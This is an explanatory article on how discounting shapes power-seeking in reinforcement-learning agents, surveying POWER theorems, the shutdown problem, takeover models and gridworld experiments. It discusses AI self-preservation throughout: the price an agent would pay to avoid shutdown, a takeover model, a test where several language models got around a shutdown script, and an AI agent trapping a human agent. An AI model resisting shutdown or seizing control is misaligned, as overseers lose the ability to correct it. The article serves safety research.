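# Discount rates and power-seeking: when far-sighted optimal policies seek power and short-sighted ones do not

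## Discounting, optimal policies and the formal meaning of power

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its designers can have it look hundreds of steps ahead or barely past the next one. People worried about humans losing control of AI systems have a practical reason to ask whether an agent's best policy, given how far ahead it looks, is likely to seek power. Seeking power here includes keeping options open, gaining control over the surroundings and avoiding shutdown. A group of theorems partly answers this question, though mostly for idealised agents.

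People suspected that the answer is often yes before the mathematics was developed. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea, known as instrumental convergence, its usual form. He argued that some things, such as staying switched on, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power played little explicit part in either work. Later researchers used it as a common heading for self-preservation, resources, information and the like.

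Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's statement combines two claims. The first is that certain things would help with most goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore pursue them. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. The mathematics concerns what would be optimal for a given goal, so it bears mainly on the first claim. Conclusions about how an actual system would behave require further argument.

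### A robot with five states

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of step-by-step decision-making. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads from each state. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. As described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), the model also includes a reward function, which gives the reward for each step, and a number γ (gamma), which sets how quickly reward loses weight with delay.

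A delivery robot at a loading dock can either press its own off switch, which turns it off permanently, or enter a corridor. From the corridor it can go to the library or the workshop, where it stays. The five states are Dock, Off, Corridor, Library and Workshop. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the robot collects for every step it spends there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible. At least one policy is always optimal from every state, so we can call a policy optimal without specifying where the robot starts.

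In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues start without a reward function. They fix the environment's states and the transitions between them, then study how optimal behaviour varies across many possible reward functions and values of γ.

### How far ahead the agent looks

A reward t steps away counts at γ^t times its face value. The discounted return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards weighted in this way:

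r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the robot's rewards are 0.6 for Off, 0.2 for Corridor, 0.9 for Library and 0.3 for Workshop. The reward at the Dock is the same whatever the robot does next, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With γ = 0.5, switching off is worth 0.6 and going to the library is worth 0.55, because the low reward in the corridor weighs heavily. With γ = 0.9, switching off is worth 5.4 and going to the library is worth 7.47. Raising γ alone changes the best policy from shutting down to carrying on.

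As γ rises, the optimal choice can switch from one option to another and then back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small example in which one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², and it is the better choice only for intermediate values of γ. The return is close to zero for a very short-sighted agent, which heavily discounts the 50, and for a very patient one, for which the −50 nearly cancels it.

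Turner and colleagues call γ the discount rate, while Chen and colleagues, like many textbooks, call it the discount factor. "Discount rate" is easy to misread because economists use it for the percentage by which value shrinks per period, so a high rate means impatience to them but patience here. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to an economist's rate of about 1% per step, and a γ of 0.9 to about 11%.

Researchers convert γ into a number of steps using the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, so the whole discounted future weighs as much as that many steps at full value. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) compares discounting to a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process ends. Such a process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

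| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Share of total weight beyond the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 37% |

The half-weight figure is easy to confuse with the effective horizon, but it is shorter. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), which applies the same arithmetic to the past, gives a half-weight figure of about 69 steps and an effective horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond both points still count. More than a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 300 steps away keeps about a twentieth of its value, so it can still determine the decision if it is large enough.

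The effective horizon is measured in steps, and a step can be any length of time. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 seconds for a machine that acts every second and 100 days for one that acts daily. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) therefore chooses γ based on clock time. In one of its set-ups, the relevant period is 100 time units and each action lasts 10, which gives an effective horizon of 10 steps and a γ of 0.9. If each action lasted one unit, the same period would require a γ of 0.99.

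The theorems assume that an agent's goals can be expressed as a sum of discounted rewards. Tarsney considers this a limitation, because many goals, such as having a particular outcome at the end, do not obviously take the form of a reward at each step.

### POWER: how well the agent could do on average

Turner and colleagues start from a common philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state, written V*(s, γ), is the discounted return of an optimal policy that starts there. It measures how well the agent can do at one goal. Averaging it over many reward functions R measures how well the agent can do at goals in general. With two corrections, that average becomes their measure, which they write in capitals:

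POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect and which should not count as control over the future. The weights on the future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, sum to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ cancels this sum and leaves a weighted average reward per future step.

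The Off state illustrates both corrections. If its reward is r, its value is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the current r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r. Now let each state's reward be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The average r is 1/2, so Off has POWER 1/2 at every γ. From the Corridor, the robot can choose the better of two rooms. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so Corridor has POWER 2/3 at every γ.

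At other states, POWER changes with γ. At the Dock, it rises from 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent, which in effect chooses between Off and Corridor, to 3/4 for a very patient one, which chooses among three places to end up. POWER can also fall with γ. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state, but must return immediately after each move. POWER at the starting state drops from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because a patient agent gives weight to the forced returns.

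An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. The definition is relative, so no action is power-seeking by itself, but rolling into the corridor seeks more POWER than switching off. Small reversible moves barely change a patient agent's POWER. If the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Large differences must come from moves that the agent cannot quickly undo, most obviously shutdown.

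An older measure, empowerment, is the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe n steps later, where n has to be chosen. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment does not converge as n grows, because it depends on whether n is odd or even. POWER takes its horizon from γ instead. They acknowledge that POWER has the weakness of assuming that the agent can find the best policy. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore also define a version based on the policies that an agent knows. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the tendency results to many kinds of suboptimal decision-making.

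### Optimality probability: how often an action is best

POWER describes the state an action leads to, but not whether an optimal agent would take the action. For that, Turner and colleagues use optimality probability, which is the probability that a reward function drawn from a given distribution has an optimal policy that takes the action.

The robot shows how far the two can come apart. With uniform rewards, rolling into the corridor seeks more POWER than switching off at every γ, by 2/3 to 1/2. For a very patient robot it is also the likelier choice, optimal for about two thirds of reward functions, because two of the three final states lie that way. For a robot with γ close to 0 it is optimal for only half. Such a robot compares the next reward in the corridor with the next reward for being off, and each is equally likely to be higher. (At exactly γ = 0 every action would tie, since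 only the present state would count, so Turner and colleagues define optimal policies there by letting γ shrink towards 0.)

Even for a fully patient agent, the action that leads to more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which, at γ = 1, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. Gaining the extra power requires a detour. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and could spend a step upgrading its teleporter to reach that spot too. The upgrade adds power but wastes time for most destinations. Proving that an action seeks POWER therefore does not prove that optimal agents tend to take it.

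### What "most reward functions" means

Both measures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If only Off ever carries reward, Off has the most POWER of any state and switching off is always optimal. To draw general conclusions, Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards without changing the rewards themselves, and count how many of these rearrangements favour each action. "Most" reward functions favour an action if, for every starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. The same procedure works for comparing POWER, with distributions of reward functions in place of single ones.

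Suppose the robot's five states have five different rewards, which can be assigned in 120 ways. A sufficiently patient robot goes to whichever of the three final states has the highest reward. Off has the highest reward in 40 of the assignments, and the library or the workshop does in the other 80. These counts are the same for any five different numbers, which is why the theorems don't require a particular distribution. However, the definition of "most" is weak enough that an even split satisfies it.

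Thorstad objects that an agent maximizes its own reward function, so facts about rearranged versions of that function do not directly show how the agent will act. Tarsney gives the best case for counting rearrangements, which is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think any one outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values most. But designers are not ignorant in this way, because they try to specify good rewards. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

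The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can roam but never leave. If the robot's Off state became ten such states, a patient robot would prefer to enter them under five sixths of the assignments, and the tendency to avoid shutdown would reverse. Ten ways of doing nothing do not seem to be ten different outcomes, but that depends on a judgment about which outcomes an agent would value differently, which cannot come from counting. Given a sensible list of outcomes, the counts are best read as a default for when little is known about an agent's goals, not as the odds that a particular trained system will resist shutdown.

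Within those limits, γ can change the count. For a robot that looks only one step ahead, the 120 assignments split into 60 for the corridor and 60 for Off. Some of the theorems hold only at γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its long-run average reward and passing rewards don't count. Options usually yield reward later, after the agent has given up something immediate or spent time getting into position to use them. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so the shorter the agent's horizon, the less those options can be worth to it.

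## Working out what a patient agent would pay to avoid shutdown

Counting reward functions shows how often an optimal agent would rather keep running, but not how much it would give up to do so. A simple case gives a price. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs and 0 once it is off. Its operators will switch it off at step k unless it pays a cost now. Paying saves the rewards from step k onwards, which are worth

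γ^k + γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + … = γ^k/(1 − γ)

An optimal agent pays any cost below that amount.

| Steps until shutdown | Highest price at γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 5.9 | 95 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 1.2 | 82 |

A patient agent would give up more reward now to avoid shutdown, both because the rewards it would lose are worth more over its longer effective horizon and because the delay before shutdown discounts them less. With shutdown five steps away, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the effective horizon by 50 and the reward the agent would give up by about 1,500.

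A patient agent may even give up all the reward it would have received before the shutdown. This is worthwhile if the shutdown is k steps away and γ^k is above one half. At γ = 0.99, that includes any shutdown fewer than 69 steps away, so an agent that learned of a shutdown 60 steps ahead would use all 60 steps to prevent it if necessary.

Operators may not fix a shutdown date in advance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that faces a constant probability p of shutdown at each step and can escape only through a takeover, which always succeeds and ends the risk for good. The risk works like extra discounting. At γ = 0.99, a 1% risk per step cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50, and the agent would give up at most 48.75 steps' worth of reward to remove the risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the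 maximum is 3.74 steps' worth. A chance that the takeover fails would lower both maximums.

### Thornley's Third Theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent discounts at a fixed rate. The problem of the title is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The Third Theorem concerns agents for which interfering with the button has a cost, such as time or computing power. It assumes that a number, called a utility, measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, and that the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

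- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Completeness:** it can rank any two options, if only as equally good.
- **Pareto Indifference:** it is indifferent between two courses of events that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

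The theorem then applies to every case in which the agent is patient, in the following sense. It would give up an amount e at an earlier step to gain G at a later one, and it would turn down an extra e at the earlier step if that meant losing L at the later one. In each such case, at least one of two things is true:

1. The agent would rather stay on, with e less earlier and G more later, than shut down before the later step.
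2. The agent would rather shut down before the later step than stay on with e more earlier and L less later.

The proof starts by comparing shutdown with staying on without trading earlier utility for later utility. By Completeness, the agent prefers staying on, prefers shutdown, or is indifferent. If it prefers staying on, patience makes staying on with the trade better still, and the first result follows by Transitivity. If it prefers shutdown, it ranks shutdown above staying on, and staying on above staying on with the reverse trade, which gives the second result. If it is indifferent, both results hold.

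Thornley reads the first result as a willingness to give up e to prevent the button from being pressed, and the second as a willingness to give up e to get it pressed. But in the first result, the agent that gives up e also collects G. If it was already indifferent about shutdown, it is giving up e to get G, which it can only collect by staying on. The theorem therefore matters most where running longer offers something worth investing in, as it usually would for an agent with work to do.

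An agent that maximizes discounted reward meets all four conditions, because it ranks everything by a single number. If the later step comes d steps after the earlier one, the agent is patient whenever G and L are larger than e/γ^d. To gain a reward of 100 five steps later, it would give up as much as 3 at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 95 at γ = 0.99. The theorem applies at any γ above 0 if the later gain is large enough, and the agent will give up more reward for the same later gain as γ rises.

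### Why useful agents are already exposed

Thornley argues that almost any useful agent has the patience the theorem requires. Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be even minimally useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 at step 1. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down at step 2 or finds nothing during step 2 and shuts down afterwards. It must then prefer finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 facts at step 1 and then shutting down. Thornley concludes that it would give up all 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. An agent that discounts at a constant rate would do this if its γ were above 50/101, which is just under one half, so an effective horizon of slightly less than two steps is enough.

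An agent with no patience at all would consider only the next step, never giving up anything for a later gain. Each action starts a new step, so Thornley expects that such an agent would appear to us to be "flailing wildly". *Why wait?* (2026) offers some support for the general link between patience and usefulness, citing recent AI work in which less discounting greatly improved performance on complex tasks. But the argument against one-step agents depends on how much happens in a step. A robot that sends fifty motor commands a second can do little with a one-step horizon, while a system whose single action is to write a whole report might do a lot. Myopic training, which reinforces each action only for its own immediate reward, relies on that possibility.

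### What a designer could give up

An agent can escape the theorem's conclusion only by violating one of its conditions, for example by being impatient. Designers could train an agent to be impatient with a reward that shrinks with delay, which Thornley considers promising. However, making an agent more impatient, so that it would sacrifice less to avoid shutdown, also tends to make it less useful. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering with the shutdown button would require a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

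Another way out is to give up Option Set Independence. Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the agent's utility so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Thornley sees some promise in this, but notes that earlier work found several ways such agents are still not safe to shut down.

Thornley has since worked mainly on giving up Completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good. Someone who can't decide between two careers, for example, may still be undecided after one employer offers slightly more money. If the agent lacks a preference between staying on and shutting down in this way, the proof doesn't apply, because improving the option of staying on needn't make the agent prefer it. The agent can still be as patient as its designers like when it compares courses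 of events of the same length.

Cullen and colleagues, a team that includes Thornley, trained agents along these lines to collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game while choosing almost at random between lengths. Thorstad objects that a longer game is often worth having. In one example, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to reach a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. The new kind of agent presses it about half the time, and would do so even if the extra steps offered a thousand coins. This agent avoids the trade-off with patience, but it performs worse wherever staying on longer would be useful.

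A more direct approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts anyone could verify that the dislike was general and strong enough. An agent can block the button, mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy or hide its own behaviour, and training might cover only some of these. Patience makes the problem worse, because a patient agent will give up more to look for methods that its training missed.

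### How γ enters the count of trained goals

The Third Theorem leaves open whether the agent will want to prevent shutdown or cause it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address this by counting the goals that favor each. They consider an agent that has learned some reward function consistent with its training and then faces a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on. They assume that rewards are never negative and that every reward function consistent with the training is equally likely.

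The argument starts with a goal for which shutting down is best, then swaps the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so the swap makes carrying on better than shutting down if the discounted number of visits to the other state is more than 1. This condition sets a separate threshold on γ for each state. If n reachable states meet the condition, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

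The thresholds are often far from 1. Suppose that an agent that avoids shutdown enters a row of 100 rooms, one step apart, and can stay in any of them permanently. The discounted number of visits to the room d steps away is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, all 100 rooms meet the condition, so at least 99% of goals favour avoiding shutdown. At γ = 0.9, the nearest 22 rooms meet it, and the bound is still 96%. At γ = 0.5, only the first room does, and the bound drops to one half. Where no state meets the condition, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the agent may still avoid shutdown.

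The bound holds up this well at moderate γ partly because the shutdown state gives a reward only once. If it gave one at every step, as the delivery robot's Off state did, repeated visits to a room could not make up for it, and the swapping argument would fail for every γ below 1. The result also depends heavily on treating all goals as equally likely. Thorstad objects that this makes training irrelevant to behavior in new situations. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, however many other things they could do with it. Current AI systems also apply much of what they learn to new situations, so n/(n + 1) is a poor estimate of how often a trained system would resist shutdown.

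### When a patient agent stops sooner

Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that rewards are never negative is important. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that shuts itself down as soon as it can, because its reward is zero in shutdown and negative in every other state. If its reward were −1 for each step it ran, it would give up as much as γ^k/(1 − γ) in reward to have someone switch it off at step k. This is the same formula as before, so a more patient agent would give up more to be switched off.

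The economists Quah and Strulovici prove in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (2013) that a more patient agent never stops earlier than a less patient one, provided that both can stop at any time and the lump sum for stopping is never negative. The result holds even when rewards are random, and it covers an agent that earns something while off, because one can subtract that amount from what it earns while running. If gains come before losses, both agents stop when the gains end. If losses come first, only the patient agent may think the later gains are worth enduring them.

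The freedom to stop at any time is essential. Suppose an agent must either shut down now, for a reward of 0, or run for two steps with rewards of 1 and then −1.05. At γ = 0.9 running is worth 0.055, so the agent runs. At γ = 0.99 running is worth about −0.04, so the more patient agent shuts down. If the agents could stop after the first step, both would take the reward of 1 and then stop.

A negative lump sum can also reverse the result. *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems* (Quah and Strulovici, 2010) gives the example of a chore that gets worse the longer one leaves it. Similarly, an agent might face a penalty for shutting down that starts at 1 and grows by 5% per step, with a deadline of 50 steps. By the deadline the penalty is about 11.5. An agent with γ = 0.9 discounts that to only 0.06 today, so it puts off shutting down until the last moment. An agent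 with γ = 0.99 discounts it to 6.9, so it shuts down at once.

Patience can also make an agent stop sooner when the agent controls how fast it works. In another example from Quah and Strulovici, an agent can hurry through a dull first stage, at a small loss of reward, to reach a rewarding second stage, after which any agent would stop. A patient agent hurries, so it stops sooner than an impatient one. In any given situation, though, it is still at least as willing to continue, provided the lump sum for stopping isn't negative.

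A request to shut down can change what an agent expects to gain from staying on. Thorstad argues that the request is evidence that staying on would do harm, and that an agent that cares about human preferences may also value complying for its own sake. For such an agent, the expected gain could become a loss, and patience would then strengthen its reason to comply. This depends on the agent's goals, because an agent indifferent to harm and to what people want would learn from the request only that someone is about to switch it off.

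### Whether impatience removes the incentive

When running is worth more than being off, a less patient agent would give up less reward to avoid shutdown, but it still has an incentive to resist. At γ = 0.5, with shutdown 50 steps away, an optimal agent would give up at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of one step's reward. It therefore still resists if doing so loses no reward. The incentive disappears only at γ = 0, where the agent is indifferent between resisting and complying.

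In Saklakov's model, even when the cost of a takeover is set to zero, taking over uses up one step, during which the agent earns no reward. Taking over is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is 0.91 for a 1% risk of shutdown per step. An agent with γ = 0.9 would leave its operators in control, but only because of that lost reward. If it could take over without losing the reward, it would do so at any γ above 0.

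A substantial loss of reward for resisting shutdown may deter an agent only while the shutdown is far off. An agent with γ = 0.5 would give up at most 0.06 in reward to prevent a shutdown five steps away, but up to 1 if it can still act one step before. Designers who rely on impatience therefore have to keep the loss from resisting large until the last moment.

*Why wait?* argues that we should weigh discounting against how fast the agent's rewards can grow. If an agent with γ = 0.9 can increase its reward by 10% per step, for example by acquiring resources, the growth almost cancels the discounting. The agent would give up 95 units of reward to avoid shutdown five steps away, the same amount as an agent with γ = 0.99 and a constant reward.

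In experiments, language models have often had to give up very little to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The test didn't measure how far ahead the models looked, so we can't tell from it whether patience played any part. But the instruction stopped all or nearly all resistance in o3 and GPT-5 without increasing what they would have to give up to resist.

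## Mapping power at short and long horizons by simulation

The delivery robot has only five states, so we can work out its POWER and optimality probabilities by hand. A maze with a few dozen cells has too many routes for that, but a computer can estimate both measures by sampling:

1. Choose an environment and a value of γ.
2. Draw a reward function at random, for example by giving each state an independent reward between 0 and 1.
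3. Find the optimal value of every state for that reward function.
4. Apply POWER's two corrections to each optimal value, and record which actions are optimal.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The average result for a state estimates its POWER, and the share of draws in which an action is optimal estimates its optimality probability.
6. Repeat the whole process at other values of γ. Using the same reward functions each time ensures that any differences come from γ and not from the draws.

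Step 3 usually uses value iteration, which starts by giving every state a value of zero. Each round replaces every state's value with that state's reward plus γ times the highest expected next-state value that any action gives. After k rounds, a state's value is the highest expected discounted reward obtainable over k steps, and further rounds change it less and less.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, gives a bound for deciding how many draws to make. With n draws, the probability that an estimated optimality probability is wrong by ε or more is at most

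2e^(−2nε²)

A sample of 738 draws is enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, and 18,445 draws are enough to keep it below 0.01. The same figures apply to POWER if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they don't depend on the size of the environment. But they only cover one state at a time. Keeping the error below 0.05 in all 31 cells of a maze at once, with the same confidence, would take up to 1,425 draws.

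At γ = 0.99, the POWER of two neighbouring cells differs by at most 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 error in each estimate. The cells can still be compared if both estimates use the same draws, because much of the error then cancels. For each reward function, the difference lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so 738 draws are enough to estimate the average difference to within 0.001.

### What can go wrong

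More draws can't correct for a poor choice of reward distribution. One of Turner's examples matches the delivery robot's choice at the Dock. With uniform rewards, the share of reward functions for which switching off is optimal falls from a half to a third as γ rises. Now suppose each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tied options share the credit equally. Switching off then gets about 42% of the credit at every γ between 0 and 1. Someone who simulated only this second case would conclude that the discount rate made no difference.

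The reward distribution can change which action is optimal most often. In another of Turner's examples, two actions are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed. If each reward is instead the larger of two uniform draws, one action is optimal about 54% of the time at γ = 0.5. A simulation with 738 draws could easily miss a difference that small.

Value iteration also slows down as γ approaches 1, because rewards further in the future matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, computing POWER to within 0.01 for a single reward function takes up to about 45 rounds at γ = 0.9, 460 at γ = 0.99 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the total reward can grow without limit, so the computer has to compare long-run average rewards instead.

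Turner proves that if an agent can get from any state to any other, as in a maze, every state has the same POWER at γ = 1, because travel time no longer counts. A map of the maze at γ = 1 would therefore show no differences between states. Just below 1, states can still differ, but only slightly. Their ranking by POWER can change with γ, but it stays fixed once γ is above some threshold.

The most serious limit is the number of states, because value iteration has to update every state in every round. One agent in a 31-cell maze has 31 possible positions, but two agents have 961 combinations and three have 29,791. For environments with too many states to list, researchers would have to train a system to estimate the values. A low estimate might then mean that a state offers little control, or only that the system failed to find a good plan.

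### One agent in a maze

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used this approach in a series of experiments at Gladstone AI. Their paper *Instrumental convergence* (2022) describes a maze of 31 open cells on a 7 × 7 grid. At each step, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Each cell has a reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. Almost all the weight falls on the next step, so POWER is close to the average of the best reward within one step. The best of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Counting staying put, a dead end has two options, so its POWER is about 2/3. A corridor has three, for about 3/4, and a junction with three exits has four, for about 4/5. The junction's location in the maze makes almost no difference.

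As γ rises towards 0.99, the highest POWER shifts to a few cells near the centre of the maze. A patient agent usually does best by travelling to a cell with a high reward and staying there, so its POWER depends on how quickly it can reach any cell. Harris and Suo compare two junctions with the same number of exits. One is at least 10 steps from the far corner, and the other is within 7 steps of every cell. At γ = 0.99, a 10-step trip uses up about 9% of the weight on future rewards before the agent arrives, and a 7-step trip about 6%.

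They found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells. But each map's colours run from its own lowest value to its highest, so a bright centre doesn't mean a large advantage.

### A human and an AI in the same maze

Harris and Suo then put two agents in the maze. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents an AI that learns much faster. Each state is a pair of positions, and each agent has its own random reward for every pair, unrelated to the other agent's.

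H first finds its best policies while A moves at random. A then finds the best response to each of these policies, which stay fixed. This order represents the AI's faster learning, but it also lets A exploit H's policies while H can't adapt.

Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER in every state and then the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They calculated this correlation first with the agents allowed to share a cell, and again with sharing forbidden, so that each agent could block the other.

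| γ | Correlation with overlap allowed | Correlation with overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the agents' goals are unrelated. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". Forbidding the agents to overlap made their interests less opposed when they were short-sighted and more opposed when they were far-sighted.

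For short-sighted agents, the main effect of forbidding overlap is that each agent loses an option when the two are adjacent. In one state, A is in a corridor cell beside H. In another, H is in the same place but A is at a junction further away. When overlap is allowed, H has more POWER in the first state (0.680 versus 0.653) because A has fewer options there. When overlap is forbidden, A blocks one of H's moves in the first state, and H has more POWER in the second (0.651 versus 0.640). A also has less POWER when the two are adjacent, so the agents share an interest in staying apart.

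Being trapped matters much more to a far-sighted agent than losing one move for one step. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and A can keep H inside by standing at the exit. A's POWER is highest when H is in that corridor and A is close enough to block the exit, and H's POWER is low in these states.

A probably benefits from trapping H because A's rewards depend on both agents' positions. Controlling where H is lets A choose from more pairs of positions. This dependence also explains all of the conflict when overlap is allowed. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, agents that could pass through each other would not affect each other, and the correlation would be zero. The experiments therefore show conflict between agents whose rewards depend on each other's positions, which is a narrower result than conflict between any two agents with unrelated goals.

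With overlap allowed, the far-sighted agents were less opposed than the short-sighted ones, and with overlap forbidden there was no difference, so the results don't show that far-sighted agents are more opposed in general. Forbidding overlap, which lets the agents get in each other's way, had different effects at short and long horizons. A physical constraint that encourages short-sighted agents to keep their distance can give a far-sighted agent a way to confine the other.

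In unpublished runs with other discount rates, Harris and Suo noticed that the advantage of blocking the corridor appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. If such jumps are common, testing an agent at a few short horizons could give false reassurance about slightly longer ones.

They say that their conclusions are based on "anecdotal examples" and that real-world rewards are sparser than uniform ones. They also found that the results depended fairly strongly on how A behaved while H was learning.

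Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay, a Python toolkit that estimates POWER for one agent and for some two-agent environments. It can reproduce every figure in the series and includes finished results for comparison. The company expected a graduate student with some Python experience to start reproducing the experiments within an hour and to have new results within a week. The toolkit makes it fairly easy to test other mazes, reward distributions and discount rates.

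### What the maps are evidence of

A POWER map shows how valuable each state is to an optimal agent, not where an agent with a particular goal will go. If the best reward is in a dead end, a patient agent will go there and stay, passing through the centre only if it is on the way.

These results apply even less directly to trained agents. Harris and Suo write of "training" their agents, but they computed the optimal policies by value iteration, with complete knowledge of the maze and the rewards. Training often produces policies that are far from optimal, and Turner and colleagues leave learned policies for later work. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, cites POWERplay as evidence that researchers have measured power-seeking in small gridworlds, but they measured the value of having power, not the seeking of it. Clark adds that whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown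 as a cost is still an open question.

### Later experiments

More recent work varies the planning horizon of optimal agents that can be shut down. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues study an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. The agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero. It maximizes total reward over a fixed number of steps, without discounting.

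In their main example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's remaining goodwill, and the user ends the conversation if it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. It can also give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 20, or an extreme answer, which has a 95% chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer is best for the user on average, earning 7, compared with 4.5 for the extreme answer and 1 for asking for more detail.

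If the assistant has 10 units of goodwill and one round left, it can't lose more than 10. The extreme answer is worth 9 to it and the moderate one 8, so it chooses the extreme answer and leaves the user to bear the rest of any loss. With enough rounds ahead, a 5% chance of losing all the remaining rounds outweighs the immediate gain, and the assistant does better by first asking for more detail. A longer horizon makes it more protective of its own survival, as the shutdown calculations would suggest, but here the short-sighted agent is the more reckless one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure this preference for survival, not POWER, and their agents are again optimal by construction.

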